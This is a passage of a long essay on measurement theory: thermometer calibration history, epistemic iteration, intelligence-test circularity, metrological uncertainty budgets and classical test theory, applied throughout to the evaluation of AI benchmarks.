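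This seems to undermine the thermoscope too, since the only evidence for it came from touch. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, quotes Chang's answer, the "principle of respect", which requires a new standard to agree with the old one well enough, but not everywhere. Consistency alone is not enough, because a blocked tube whose liquid never moved would also give one reading for the lukewarm bucket. People would reject the tube because it would give that same reading for ice and boiling water, which anyone can tell apart by touch.

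To give thermometers a numerical scale, instrument makers needed fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. Early proposals included melting butter and deep cellars. Boiling water was a better choice, but its boiling point varied. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the air, and the water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled. Thermometer makers avoided this problem by using the steam instead, which stays close to 100 °C even when the water below it is several degrees hotter.

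### Mercury, alcohol and water

Suppose a maker marks 0 where water freezes and 100 at the steam point, and divides the space between into equal degrees. Thermometers filled with different liquids then agree at both ends and disagree in the middle, as figures from Chang's book show:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |

De Luc looked for the best thermometer liquid by testing thermometers in mixtures of hot and cold water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should settle halfway between their temperatures, and he calculated the temperatures of other mixtures in the same way. In a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees, on a scale where water boils at 80, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. Because mercury came closest, he concluded that nature had given it to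 people for making thermometers.

But De Luc's calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. The chemist John Dalton denied this in 1808 and argued that the mixtures were really hotter than De Luc supposed. René-Just Haüy, who held a different theory of heat, had concluded that they were cooler. De Luc's test could be no more trustworthy than the disputed theory behind it.

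### Regnault's comparisons

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed much less theory. He required thermometers of the same type to agree with one another. If they don't, that type cannot measure temperature reliably, whatever temperature is.

Mercury thermometers failed. Their glass expands as well as their mercury, and different kinds of glass expand by different amounts. Regnault's results, as NYU's notes give them, include these readings in degrees Celsius:

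| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

In the last row, the two mercury thermometers differ by 6.5 degrees. That difference is evidence against mercury even if the air thermometer is wrong, because we use the air reading only to label the row.

Regnault's air thermometers kept air at a fixed volume and measured its pressure, which rises with temperature. He filled two of them to different densities, so that at 0 °C the pressure was about 763 millimetres of mercury in one and 583 in the other. The largest gap he found between their readings was near 340 °C, where they read 339.68 and 339.39. He had to use mercury thermometers, the type he had discredited, to correct for the air in the thin connecting tubes. This introduced little error because the tubes held very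 little air and weren't very hot.

Chang traces Regnault's demand to what he calls the principle of single value: a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. He thinks neither logic nor experience can prove the principle. A strict operationalist could reject it and say that crystal-glass temperature and ordinary-glass temperature are two different quantities, each measured perfectly. But anyone who accepts it can find fault with an instrument without knowing the true value.

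The test can only count against a type of thermometer, though. Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) that Regnault had shown that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, not that they were correct, and that someone could always think of another condition to vary. Air thermometers might all have shared the same error. Two types of thermometer might also have both passed the test but disagreed with each other.

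Regnault compared air with other gases. According to *Standard Scale of Temperatures*, a chapter in an early twentieth-century textbook, thermometers filled with hydrogen or carbon dioxide agreed with the air thermometer to within about 0.2 degrees at temperatures up to 325 °C. He attributed the small differences to experimental error, concluded that one gas would do as well as another, and chose air. Sulphur dioxide was an exception, as a thermometer filled with it read about 3 degrees lower than the air thermometer near 320 °C.

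Later experimenters found that the other gases differed too. In the 1880s Pierre Chappuis, at the International Bureau at Sèvres, detected steady differences that Regnault's apparatus had been too coarse to show. Between 0 and 100 °C, nitrogen differed from hydrogen by about 0.01 degrees and from carbon dioxide by up to 0.06. The Bureau responded by making hydrogen the standard gas, at a fixed volume and a specified starting pressure.

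### Thomson's theoretical scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had already objected to this kind of solution in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848). He complained that a rigorous standard required choosing a specific gas at a specific pressure. He wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance.

Thomson based his 1848 temperature scale on the theory of heat engines. In 1824 Sadi Carnot had described an imaginary engine with no friction or other losses, which takes heat from a hot body, does work, and passes heat on to a cold body. Carnot showed that the engine's efficiency depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance is inside. Thomson defined the degree so that a unit of heat falling by one degree in this engine would produce the same amount of work anywhere on the scale. His scale differed considerably from the familiar one, with 200 degrees on the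 air thermometer corresponding to about 180 on his.

He soon gave it up. Carnot had assumed that all the heat reaches the cold body, and James Joule persuaded Thomson that the engine turns some of it into work. In 1854 Thomson proposed a new definition:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Q₁ is the heat the engine takes in at temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at T₂. Thomson knew that temperatures defined this way would nearly match those of the air thermometer, counted from absolute zero, even though his scale was abstract and would be used to correct that thermometer.

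Nobody can build Carnot's engine, but a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show Thomson's temperature exactly. Joule and Thomson therefore measured how much real gases differ from an ideal gas. They forced gas through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, but a real gas such as air cools slightly. From the cooling they calculated that the air thermometer read about 0.04 degrees too high at 40 °C and 0.41 degrees too low at 300 °C.

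The calculation required temperatures, which they could only read from ordinary thermometers. NYU's notes describe how Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier later dealt with this circle. They wrote the gas law as

pv = (1 − φ)RT, with φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³

Here p is the pressure, v the volume, R a constant and T the absolute temperature. φ measures how far the gas departs from the ideal, p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the temperature of melting ice. The experimenter starts with the air thermometer's reading as T, calculates φ, corrects the thermometer, and repeats. At 300 °C and standard pressure, φ is only about 0.00013, and starting with a temperature that is 0.4 degrees off changes φ by about 0.2 percent. The second correction is therefore more than a thousand times smaller than the first. Chang adds that experimenters should not assume the corrections will shrink like this, and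 should check for every gas.

### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration. People start an inquiry from a standard they know to be imperfect, use what they learn to refine or correct it, and start the next inquiry from the improved standard. He took the idea from mathematics, where someone can solve an equation by guessing an answer and repeatedly applying a rule that brings the guess closer. Science has no such rule, and Chang admits that his account is vague about how people get from one stage to the next.

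Each stage may add to what came before, as when makers put numbers on a thermoscope, or overturn part of it. Chang compares the second case to seeing the scratches on his glasses while wearing them.

He counts a change as progress if it strengthens any feature that people generally recognise as a virtue in knowledge. The features he names, many of them from lists by earlier philosophers, include:

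- consistency, which the thermoscope had and the two hands in the lukewarm bucket lacked
- precision, which rose from whole degrees to Chappuis's hundredths
- scope, as when air thermometers let experimenters measure heat at which mercury boils
- support from more general theories, which Thomson supplied
- simplicity, explanatory power, testability, and success in predicting new phenomena

The list leaves out truth because nobody can compare a measurement with the truth to see how close it is. Chang reports that this disappoints some scientific realists, since a process can converge without converging on the truth. The dispute matters little for choosing between thermometers. A realist and Chang can both prefer air thermometers to mercury ones for Regnault's reasons, and disagree only about whether the air thermometer's readings were closer to a value that existed before anyone had defined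 the scale.

Iteration can also fail. Chang mentions alchemy, which led to useful discoveries but not to gold. He says people who reach a dead end have to go back and start somewhere else.

### The same loop in intelligence testing

Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research* (2025), argues that intelligence testing repeated a similar loop for a century without making progress, which he calls "degenerate bootstrapping". He objects that nothing outside the loop ever corrected it. He doesn't blame the early testers for starting with a rough definition and a rough test, since every science has to.

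Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first scale in 1905 to find Paris schoolchildren who needed special classes. They compared its results with outside opinion, such as teachers' assessments, and changed the parts that disagreed. Lewis Terman adapted the scale for the United States in 1916, removing questions that were too hard or too easy for each age. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, and Terman concluded that intelligence varies continuously, with no sharp line between bright and dull. But his choice of questions had largely produced the curve. In 1937 Terman and Maud Merrill conceded that testers had to assume a bell curve to build a scale with equal units, and compared this to "lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps". They also dropped questions that favoured one sex, and judged the new version by how well it agreed with the old one.

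David Wechsler, who built the main rival scale, saw the circularity. He asked how progress at school could confirm a test that Binet had designed to improve on teachers' opinions. According to Akbay, Wechsler then relied on the same kinds of evidence for his own test.

Wechsler's question is less damaging than it sounds, because the thermoscope had the same relationship to touch. But testers had no equivalent of the three buckets to give them a reason to trust the test over a teacher when the two disagreed about a child. Akbay thinks their other evidence could not provide one. School exams resemble the tests, and a person's occupation depends heavily on schooling. Psychologists derive the underlying abilities from the test scores themselves, using factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping scores that rise and fall together. When Alan Kaufman based a test on theories of how the brain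 processes information, critics objected that it did not measure the abilities in the leading classification, which rested on correlations between earlier tests.

Brain scans might offer a way to improve on intelligence tests. In 1988 Richard Haier found that people with higher scores used less brain energy while solving puzzles, though a 2013 study found that on harder tasks their task-specific brain networks were more active. Akbay considers such findings promising but objects that researchers still judge a brain measure by how closely it follows IQ, which is like accepting a thermoscope only as long as it matches how warm things feel to the hand.

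Akbay probably overstates the lack of progress, at least by Chang's standards. Akbay accepts that modern tests are more reliable and less biased, and consistency is one of those standards. Wechsler also fixed a defect in the scoring. Under the old formula, children equally far below the average for their age, relative to the spread of scores, got 76 at six and 84 at fourteen. Wechsler's scoring gave them the same number, but he achieved this by redefining the score, not by learning anything new about intelligence.

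### Prediction as an outside check

Defenders of intelligence tests can answer that the tests predict things that matter. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein wrote in 1973 that the virtue of a young science like psychology was "pragmatic predictiveness" over a limited range of events. Terman made a similar case in the 1920s when he praised the tests for making psychology useful. Although the tests resemble school exams, their ability to predict grades is still informative, because teachers set the grades and the test scores could have failed to match them.

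Job performance is a more independent check, and Akbay puts its correlation with test scores at only about 0.2. A correlation that weak could still be useful to an employer. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, and she hires the top tenth of applicants by score, her average hire will outperform about 64 percent of applicants, compared with 50 percent if she hires at random. The true correlation may be higher, since firms can usually observe only the people they hired, and leaving out low scorers tends to weaken a correlation.

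The tests' predictive success therefore shows that they detect something beyond test performance, but it doesn't show what, which was Block and Dworkin's objection. If each generation of tests predicted better than the last, that would be evidence of progress, but the defence Akbay reports rests only on the tests being useful. He says their content and format have hardly changed in a century.

### When mutual correction works

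Regnault did not know in advance whether his mercury thermometers would agree, and when they disagreed he stopped trusting them. Terman and Merrill removed the questions that would have prevented the result they expected, so getting that result was not evidence for or against the test. People can learn from mutual correction only if they are willing to let the instrument fail, instead of adjusting it until it passes.

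They also need checks that don't share the instrument's faults. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which turns a temperature difference into an electric current, and got −40.5 °C. According to NYU's notes, six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of his result. Like the Kibble balance and the silicon sphere, the two methods rely on different physics, so they are unlikely to share an error.

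Physicists were also lucky that gases behave so much alike. If no single quantity underlies intelligence scores, more honest checks would not have produced a better measure, though they might have revealed the lack of such a quantity sooner.

Developers of AI benchmarks can easily get into the empty kind of loop if they judge a second arithmetic benchmark by whether it ranks models as the first one did. Suppose the first wrongly ranked model B above model A. A second benchmark with fresh questions and a correct key would put A above B, and the developers would reject the better test. A more useful check would be to have both models total a firm's invoices and compare the results with totals that accountants had worked out separately. The developers would agree beforehand that a mismatch would count against the benchmark.

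## Measurement error when the true value is out of reach

Regnault's comparison showed that two mercury thermometers could differ by 6.5 degrees, but it couldn't show how far either was from the true temperature. If error is distance from the true value, calculating it seems to require knowing that value, which would make measuring unnecessary. Metrologists instead estimate how large the error could reasonably be, using what they know about the instrument, the object and the surroundings.

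### True values and uncertainty

JCGM's entry *true quantity value* defines a true value as one "consistent with the definition of a quantity", so the number of true values depends on how much the definition specifies. "The temperature of this room" does not specify where in the room, or when. If the air is at 19 degrees near the floor and 22 near the ceiling, any value in between fits the description. Adding "one metre above the floor, in the middle, at noon" can narrow the range, which a better thermometer cannot do, but no description specifies every detail. JCGM calls the uncertainty that remains definitional uncertainty, and treats it as the smallest that any measurement of the quantity can achieve in practice.

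JCGM lists three attitudes to true values. The first is that a quantity has exactly one true value, which nobody can know in practice. The second is that a quantity has a set of true values, because no definition is complete, and that nobody can know the set either. The third is to do without true values and judge results by whether they are compatible with one another.

An operationalist could accept JCGM's definition, because the value consistent with her definition of arithmetic ability is simply the benchmark score.

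In 1977 the committee that supervises the International Bureau at Sèvres asked it to address the lack of agreement on how to express uncertainty. This led to the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) of 1993. The GUM shifted attention from error to uncertainty, which it defined as a parameter, such as a standard deviation, that describes "the dispersion of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand", the quantity someone intends to measure. Unlike error, which depends on the true value, uncertainty depends on the evidence. If a poor thermometer happens to show exactly the right temperature, its error is zero, but its user still has good reason to be uncertain.

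The guide calls its view "operational" because it treats a result as simply the value that someone attributes to the measurand. This is much weaker than Bridgman's thesis, since the guide does not say that temperature is nothing more than the values people attribute to it.

Metrologists have since argued about whether to bring true values back into the definition. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a new introduction to the GUM, describes uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after a measurement. In *What is measurement uncertainty?* (2025), Mari, Brown and colleagues object that this turns a mathematical quantity into a psychological one. They also object that the description refers to a true value, which people generally don't know, and assumes that a quantity has only one, when most everyday quantities have no single true value.

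In 2025 JCGM proposed a compromise definition that kept "doubt" but omitted "true" as redundant. Of the roughly 450 people who gave their opinion at an online meeting that July, two-thirds favoured the new definition, but half said they needed more justification for it. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the group drafting the fourth edition of the vocabulary then went back to the old definition, and in January 2026 the committee agreed to put that draft to a vote. ISO scheduled its own vote for 21 April to 14 July.

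### From a reading to a result

Several philosophers, including Eran Tal, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on measurement, have studied how metrologists evaluate accuracy without access to true values. These philosophers distinguish an instrument's indication from a measurement outcome. An indication is the instrument's state when the measurement process ends, such as the digits on a display or the marks on a questionnaire. An outcome is a claim about the object being measured, usually with a unit and an uncertainty, such as that its mass is 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68 percent.

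To infer the outcome from the indication, we need a model of the measuring process, a simplified description of how the object, the instrument and the surroundings produce the reading. Suppose a thermometer on a sunny wall reads 20 degrees. If we model the thermometer as being at the same temperature as the air, the outcome is an air temperature of 20 degrees. If we model it as 2 degrees warmer than the air because of the sunlight, the outcome is 18 degrees.

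Tal treats calibration as a test of such a model. A technician may start by assuming that a thermometer reads too high by the same amount at every temperature. She compares it with a reference thermometer and finds an error of 0.12 degrees at 20 degrees but 0.30 at 80, so she replaces the constant correction with one that depends on temperature. She has learned something about how the thermometer works as well as what to subtract from its readings.

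### An uncertainty budget for a thermometer

Suppose a mercury thermometer reads 20.00 degrees in a tank of water. An earlier calibration showed that it reads 0.12 degrees too high near that temperature. A simple model of the process is:

T = R + D + C

T is the temperature of the water, R is the reading, D is the distance from the observer's chosen mark to the actual top of the mercury, and C is the correction.

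The marks on the thermometer are 0.1 degrees apart and the observer takes the nearest one, so the mercury could be up to 0.05 degrees above or below it. If all positions in that range are equally likely, D averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1/√12, or about 0.03 degrees. The correction has an uncertainty of 0.05 degrees, which comes from the reference thermometer, small temperature differences in the calibration bath, and scatter between repeated comparisons. JCGM allows estimating these contributions statistically, as with the scatter, or from other information, such as the reference thermometer's certificate.

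| | Value (°C) | Uncertainty (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, to the nearest mark | 20.00 | 0.03 |
| Correction | −0.12 | 0.05 |
| Result | 19.88 | 0.06 |

The last uncertainty is the root of the summed squares:

√(0.05² + 0.03²) = √0.0034 ≈ 0.06

The calibration error and the rounding error in today's reading are independent, so they sometimes partly cancel. For independent errors, the squares of the standard deviations add. Adding 0.05 and 0.03 directly to get 0.08 would be right only if the two errors always rose and fell together. In a more complicated model, metrologists first multiply each uncertainty by how much the result changes when that input changes by one unit. Here each multiplier is 1.

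If the possible values follow a bell curve, the temperature has about a 68 percent chance of lying within 0.06 degrees of 19.88. To be more confident, someone can multiply the uncertainty by a coverage factor, which IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022) describes as a number larger than one. A factor of 2 gives a range of about 19.76 to 20.00 degrees, which has about a 95 percent chance of containing the temperature.

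The correction does not require the true temperature of the tank, because the 0.12 degrees is an error relative to the reference thermometer. Under JCGM's entry *measurement error*, an error is known if the uncertainty of the standard is negligible. Here that uncertainty is not negligible, so the budget includes it. The remaining error in 19.88 is unknown, but 0.06 indicates its likely size if the model is right. If the glass has changed shape since the calibration, the correction may no longer apply, and the calculation will not show this.

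### Agreement within stated uncertainties

A second measurement might reveal it. Suppose a platinum resistance thermometer, with its own model and calibration, gives 19.95 degrees with an uncertainty of 0.04. The two results differ by 0.07, and the uncertainty of that difference is √(0.06² + 0.04²), also about 0.07. Metrologists call two results compatible if they differ by no more than a chosen multiple of this uncertainty, often 2, so these results are well within that limit. If the platinum thermometer had given 20.20, the difference would have been more than four times the uncertainty, and at least one of the two models would probably be wrong.

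Tal judges accuracy by this kind of agreement. The encyclopedia contrasts two ways of understanding accuracy. The familiar one compares measuring to shooting arrows at a target, where accurate shots land near the centre and precise shots land close together. But in measurement, nobody can see the centre. On the other understanding, a result is accurate if the values that people could reasonably attribute to the quantity, given all the evidence, lie close together. Scatter then counts as one kind of inaccuracy because it widens the range of reasonable values, as does a poorly known correction.

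These philosophers require both that instruments agree and that the model fit what people already know about the quantity. Two identical thermometers on the same sunny wall will agree, but it takes some knowledge of how sunlight heats glass to see that neither gives the temperature of the air.

Results also agree easily when their stated uncertainties are large. Two thermometers with stated uncertainties of 5 degrees will hardly ever conflict, but they will be of little use. A laboratory that states a small uncertainty is more likely to be shown wrong. The laboratories that realised the new kilogram stated small uncertainties, and the disagreement between their results suggested that someone's model was incomplete.

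### Whether to keep true values

The philosopher Paul Teller argues that the quantities physicists usually measure do not have definite values. His example, in the encyclopedia's summary, is the speed of sound in air. It is about 331 metres per second at 0 °C and 343 at 20 °C, and it also depends on humidity and the mixture of gases. The description "dry air at 20 °C" is still an idealisation, since no real body of air has exactly the same temperature and composition throughout. Removing every idealisation would take an infinite amount of detail. Teller concludes that a phrase meant to pick out one exact speed refers to nothing in the world. He keeps the idea of accuracy as a useful fiction, with which scientists can check whether results are consistent as if they were measuring an exact value.

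Others leave open whether true values exist and do without them. The encyclopedia cites Nadine de Courtenay and Fabien Grégis (2017) for the view that accuracy is agreement among reasonable values, which does not presuppose a true one. Mari and colleagues also take no position on whether true values exist. They think an advantage of the 1993 definition is that both sides can use it. People who believe in true values can interpret uncertainty as concerning how close a result is to one, and people who don't can interpret it as concerning the quality of the information.

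Defenders of true values can point out that an estimate has to be an estimate of something. JCGM's 2023 introduction describes measurement as producing an estimate of a true value, and statistical methods of estimation usually assume that a true value exists. Even the range calculated above is defined, in the standard definition that IAS reproduces, as containing the "set of true quantity values" with a stated probability. It is hard to say what that probability refers to if there are no true values.

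A result can still be wrong even though, as Teller's argument shows, there is rarely exactly one true value. If every reasonable way of completing the description puts the speed of sound in a room between 342 and 345 metres per second, a result of 400 is wrong on all of them. Field's rule for Newton's "mass" works in the same way. In a well-stirred tank the temperature might vary by only a few thousandths of a degree, which hardly matters when the uncertainty is 0.06 degrees, and JCGM then allows people to treat the true value as "essentially unique". Whether there is exactly one true value matters more when the definition is vague. "Arithmetic ability" does not specify how much division counts relative to multiplication, so it may have a wide range of true values, like the temperature of the room.

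### Mistakes that every procedure shares

Both thermometers might have inherited an error from the same faulty reference, as Bridgman's gauges apparently did from his figure for mercury. Let s be that error, and e₁ and e₂ their separate errors:

- first result = T + s + e₁
- second result = T + s + e₂
- difference = e₁ − e₂

The shared error has disappeared from the difference. If s is 0.10 degrees, both results are 0.10 too high and may agree perfectly.

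Robert Millikan's measurements of the charge of the electron contained an error of this kind. He calculated the charge from how fast tiny drops of oil moved through air, which required a figure for the air's viscosity. That figure was too low, which made his 1917 value for the charge about 0.6 percent too low, roughly six times the uncertainty he had stated. Anyone who repeated the experiment with the same viscosity would have confirmed his value. Physicists found the error only after measurements with X-rays and crystals, which didn't depend on the viscosity of air, gave a higher charge.

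So agreement between procedures is better evidence when they rely on different assumptions. The encyclopedia discusses someone who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. She can calibrate it against a gas thermometer that measures pressure at a fixed volume. This gives her a separate reason to trust the mercury thermometer's readings, so the test isn't circular even though that thermometer works only because mercury expands.

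It is harder to avoid relying on a whole theory. Thomas Kuhn pointed out in 1961 that John Dalton's law, which says that elements combine in whole-number proportions, at first conflicted with some of the best measurements available. Chemists improved their methods by assuming the law was true. Their later results agreed with the law, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they had partly used the law to decide which methods were good. Kuhn thought measurements could test such a theory only against a rival theory.

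Tal's account cannot rule out a shared mistake, and neither can any other account on which people have no direct access to true values. Someone who believes in true values can say that Millikan's result was always 0.6 percent too low, whereas someone who defines accuracy by the evidence available at the time would have to say that it was accurate in 1917 and became inaccurate once the X-ray results arrived. The first description is closer to how physicists talk and explains why they looked for a fault in the old experiment, but it would not have helped anyone find the fault in 1917.

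### A model of the process for a benchmark

The group responsible for the GUM held a workshop on AI in November 2025 and, according to JCGM, concluded that metrology and AI need a shared terminology. A benchmark score resembles an indication, since it describes how a run ended. To infer from it what a model can do, evaluators need an account of how ability and circumstances together produce the score.

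In *Position*, Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson propose that evaluators state such an account openly, as a theory of capability. The simplest one takes a score to be a stable level of performance plus random error that averages out to zero, an idea test theorists developed for people. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems break this assumption, because many of their errors are systematic. Rewording a question can change the answer, and so can the settings used to generate it or the text that comes before it. They therefore add a term for each:

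result on a question = ability on that question + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + … + random error

With a model like this, evaluators could draw up an uncertainty budget. Suppose model F scores 80 on a 100-question arithmetic benchmark, and a check finds that the answer key marked two right answers wrong. Correcting this raises the score to 82. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, a score near 80 has a sampling uncertainty of about 4 points. Trials with different wordings suggest another 3 points of uncertainty. The estimated success rate is then 82 percent, with a combined uncertainty of √(4² + 3²), or 5 points. Another model with a corrected score of 84 might well be no better than F.

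The 3 points for wording depend on a further assumption. Jo and Wilson show that evaluators can separate ability from the effect of wording only if that effect averages zero over all the natural ways of asking a question. Most benchmarks have only one wording per question, and the same people or the same process usually produced all the wordings. If model F does worse with their style, that style lowers its score on every question, just as the faulty reference affected both thermometers. Jo and Wilson recommend testing several wordings, but admit that choosing them is a modelling decision.

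Evaluators also have to decide what ability is. One theory gives more credit for harder questions. Another divides ability into separate skills, so that 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. The second theory allows for slips, where a model has the skills but answers wrongly, and for guesses, where it answers correctly without them. The result can depend heavily on the probability assigned to guessing. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model can multiply, and that a model that can multiply gets a given product right 95 percent of the time. If a model that can't multiply would get it right only 5 percent of the time, a correct answer raises the chance that the tested model can multiply to 95 percent. If the answers have leaked, and a model that can't multiply would also be right 95 percent of the time, the chance stays at 50 percent, so Model B's correct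 answers would be no evidence that it can multiply.

Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the answers of seven open language models on eight tasks, including recognising sarcasm and recommending films. Average accuracy and the theory that accounts for question difficulty generally ranked the models in the same order. But one model had the same accuracy on two tasks and received a lower ability estimate on the one with easier questions. The two theories based on skills also disagreed. Under the first, only weak social reasoning could explain poor film recommendations. The second added world knowledge as a skill, so weak world knowledge could explain some of the poor performance, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. As with the thermometer in the sun, the same indications led to different outcomes under different theories.

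Jo and Wilson regard none of the theories as strictly better than the others. They ask evaluators to fill in a card that states what a higher score means, which skills the tasks involve, which sources of systematic variation they allowed for, and whether the conclusions hold under other theories. This last check is weaker than comparing mercury with platinum, because all four theories used the same answers and a wrong answer key would have affected them all. A better test would be to give the models the relevant facts about each film and ask for recommendations again. If the models had lacked knowledge, their recommendations should improve, but if they had reasoned badly about people's tastes, the facts should make little difference.

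Some engineers would say they need none of this, because they use benchmarks only to see quickly whether a change has helped. Jo and Wilson accept that use, but reply that it still involves assumptions about which differences are noise, and that people often quote the scores later for other purposes. A comparison can succeed without a model of the process if the same error affects both sides. For example, a scale that reads 20 grams too high still shows which of two bags is heavier. But the faulty answer key affects models A and B in opposite directions, so an engineer who compared their scores would choose the wrong one.

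## True scores in test theory and the errors they hide

Psychologists have a standard way of separating a test score from its error, called classical test theory. It starts from one equation:

X = T + E

In test theory, the score someone gets (X) is the sum of their true score (T) and an error (E). The operationalist seemed to lack a true value that a score can miss, and T looks like one. But test theorists define the true score by the test itself, so a score can be badly misleading and still have no error in their sense.

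### How test theorists define the true score

The equation comes from astronomy. An astronomer who measures a planet's position many times gets slightly different results. If many small, independent disturbances cause the differences, the results scatter evenly around the planet's real position, and their average is a good estimate of it. This assumption about telescopes and weather can be false. If the telescope is misaligned, the average will be wrong too.

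Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, whose 1968 textbook gave the theory its standard form, could not assume that people can be measured repeatedly like planets, because people remember their earlier answers and get tired. As Borsboom explains in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), they turned to a thought experiment by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. Someone asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brain so that he forgets the question, and repeats this many times. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and he says yes 70 percent of the time, his true score is 0.7. In general, a true score is the average score someone would get over endless independent repetitions.

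It follows that the error averages zero:

- T = average of X
- E = X − T
- average of E = (average of X) − T = T − T = 0

The astronomer had to assume that errors cancel out, and could have found that they didn't. Lord and Novick define the true score so that errors must cancel out, and Borsboom objects that this turns the theory into a tautology.

The definition also changes what counts as error. Over endless repetitions only random error averages out, so:

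true score = true value + systematic error

If the kitchen scale that reads 20 grams too high were a psychological test, the 500-gram weight would have a true score of 520.

Evaluators of AI systems can test a language model repeatedly without it remembering earlier tests, which Lazarsfeld could only imagine doing with Mr Brown. Unless its developers have given it a memory, the model starts each session in the same state. If they run model A a thousand times on the arithmetic benchmark, it solves every problem correctly and scores 95 every time. Its true score is therefore 95, and its measurement error is zero on every run. Model B has a true score of 100, also with no measurement error, although five of its answers are wrong.

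### Reliability

Test theorists judge a test largely by its reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

reliability = variance of T / variance of X

Nobody can observe the true score T, but researchers can still estimate a test's reliability by giving the test to the same people twice. If their true scores stay the same and the errors on the two occasions are independent, the two sets of results vary together only because of the true scores, and the correlation between the results equals the reliability.

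Any bias that stays the same on both occasions also makes the results correlate. Suppose developers give an arithmetic test to a large group of models. Differences in ability produce a variance of 80, and random error adds 20. The developers then switch to multiple choice, which suits some models better than others for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Each model gains or loses a fixed number of points. These biases average zero across the group and have a variance of 20.

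| | Original test | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from ability | 80 | 80 |
| Variance from stable bias | 0 | 20 |
| Variance from random error | 20 | 20 |
| Total variance | 100 | 120 |
| Reliability | 80/100 = 0.80 | 100/120 = 0.83 |
| Share of variance from ability | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The test has become a worse guide to arithmetic, but its reliability has gone up. Developers who kept whichever version was more reliable would keep the wrong one. (A bias that was the same for every model would add no variance and leave the reliability unchanged.)

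The standard error of measurement, the usual measure of uncertainty, doesn't reveal the problem either. Brennan (2004), in *Some Perspectives on Inconsistencies Among Measurement Models*, gives its formula as the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). This comes to √20, or about 4.5 points, for both versions of the test, but the typical distance between a model's score and its ability has grown from 4.5 points to √40, or about 6.3.

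Reliability also depends on the group being tested. If the models were so alike that ability contributed a variance of only 5, the original test would have a reliability of 5/25, or 0.20, with the same questions. If only models A and B were tested, the benchmark with the faulty key would rank them in the wrong order every time, yet it would be perfectly reliable because each model gets the same score on every run.

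Borsboom invents an absurd test to show how little reliability guarantees. People say whether they would like to be a military leader, solve an arithmetic problem, and say whether they are over six feet tall. The tester adds up the points and multiplies the total by the number of letters in the person's name. Names and heights hardly change from day to day, so the test would probably be highly reliable, though it measures nothing that anyone has a theory about.

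### Chicks, patients and platonic true scores

Lord and Novick knew that a true score in classical test theory can differ from the actual fact about the thing measured, which they called the "platonic" true score. Their example was sorting newly hatched chicks by sex, which is difficult to do by looking. Suppose a sorter scores females as 1 and males as 0, and would call a particular female chick female in nine out of ten independent attempts. The chick's true score in classical test theory is 0.9, but its platonic true score is 1 because it is female.

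Borsboom adapts the example to Alzheimer's disease, which doctors could confirm only by autopsy. Suppose a test detects the disease in 80 percent of attempts on patients who have it, and correctly clears patients who don't have it in 70 percent. If a positive result scores 1 and a negative result scores 0, the true scores are 0.80 for patients with the disease and 0.30 for patients without it. But error can also be measured against the patient's real condition. A patient with the disease then gets a result that is either right or 1 too low, and the errors average −0.20. A patient without it gets a result that is either right or 1 too high, and the errors average +0.30. The errors no longer average zero for each patient, and they depend on whether the patient is ill, which the equations of classical test theory rule out.

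Kroc and Zumbo (2018), in *Calibration of Measurements*, prove that if a yes-or-no measurement of a yes-or-no fact can be wrong, it cannot fit the classical model with the fact itself as the true score. This result applies to any benchmark question that a program marks right or wrong, if evaluators take the mark to indicate whether the model being tested knows the answer.

Kroc and Zumbo suggest a weaker requirement, that errors cancel out across the whole group under study. For example, birdwatchers often confuse two similar species of gull that interbreed on the Pacific coast of North America. Their total counts of each species over a year may still be about right if they mistake each for the other equally often. The arithmetic benchmark meets this requirement for models A and B, whose average score and average number of right answers are both 97.5. The scores therefore give the exact average,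 even though they give the wrong answer about which model is better.

Borsboom argues that classical test theory can't be fixed by declaring that the true score on an arithmetic test is arithmetic ability, because a true score belongs to one particular test. A second arithmetic test has its own true score, much as measuring with a rod and with a light beam gave Bridgman two concepts of length. The two true scores might be equal, but the theory provides no way to say that they are equal because both tests measure the same ability. In *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (2006), Borsboom calls classical test theory the "statistical handmaiden" of operationalism. He thinks most psychologists would reject operationalism if asked, but that in their research they add up the answers to a questionnaire and treat the total as if it were the attribute.

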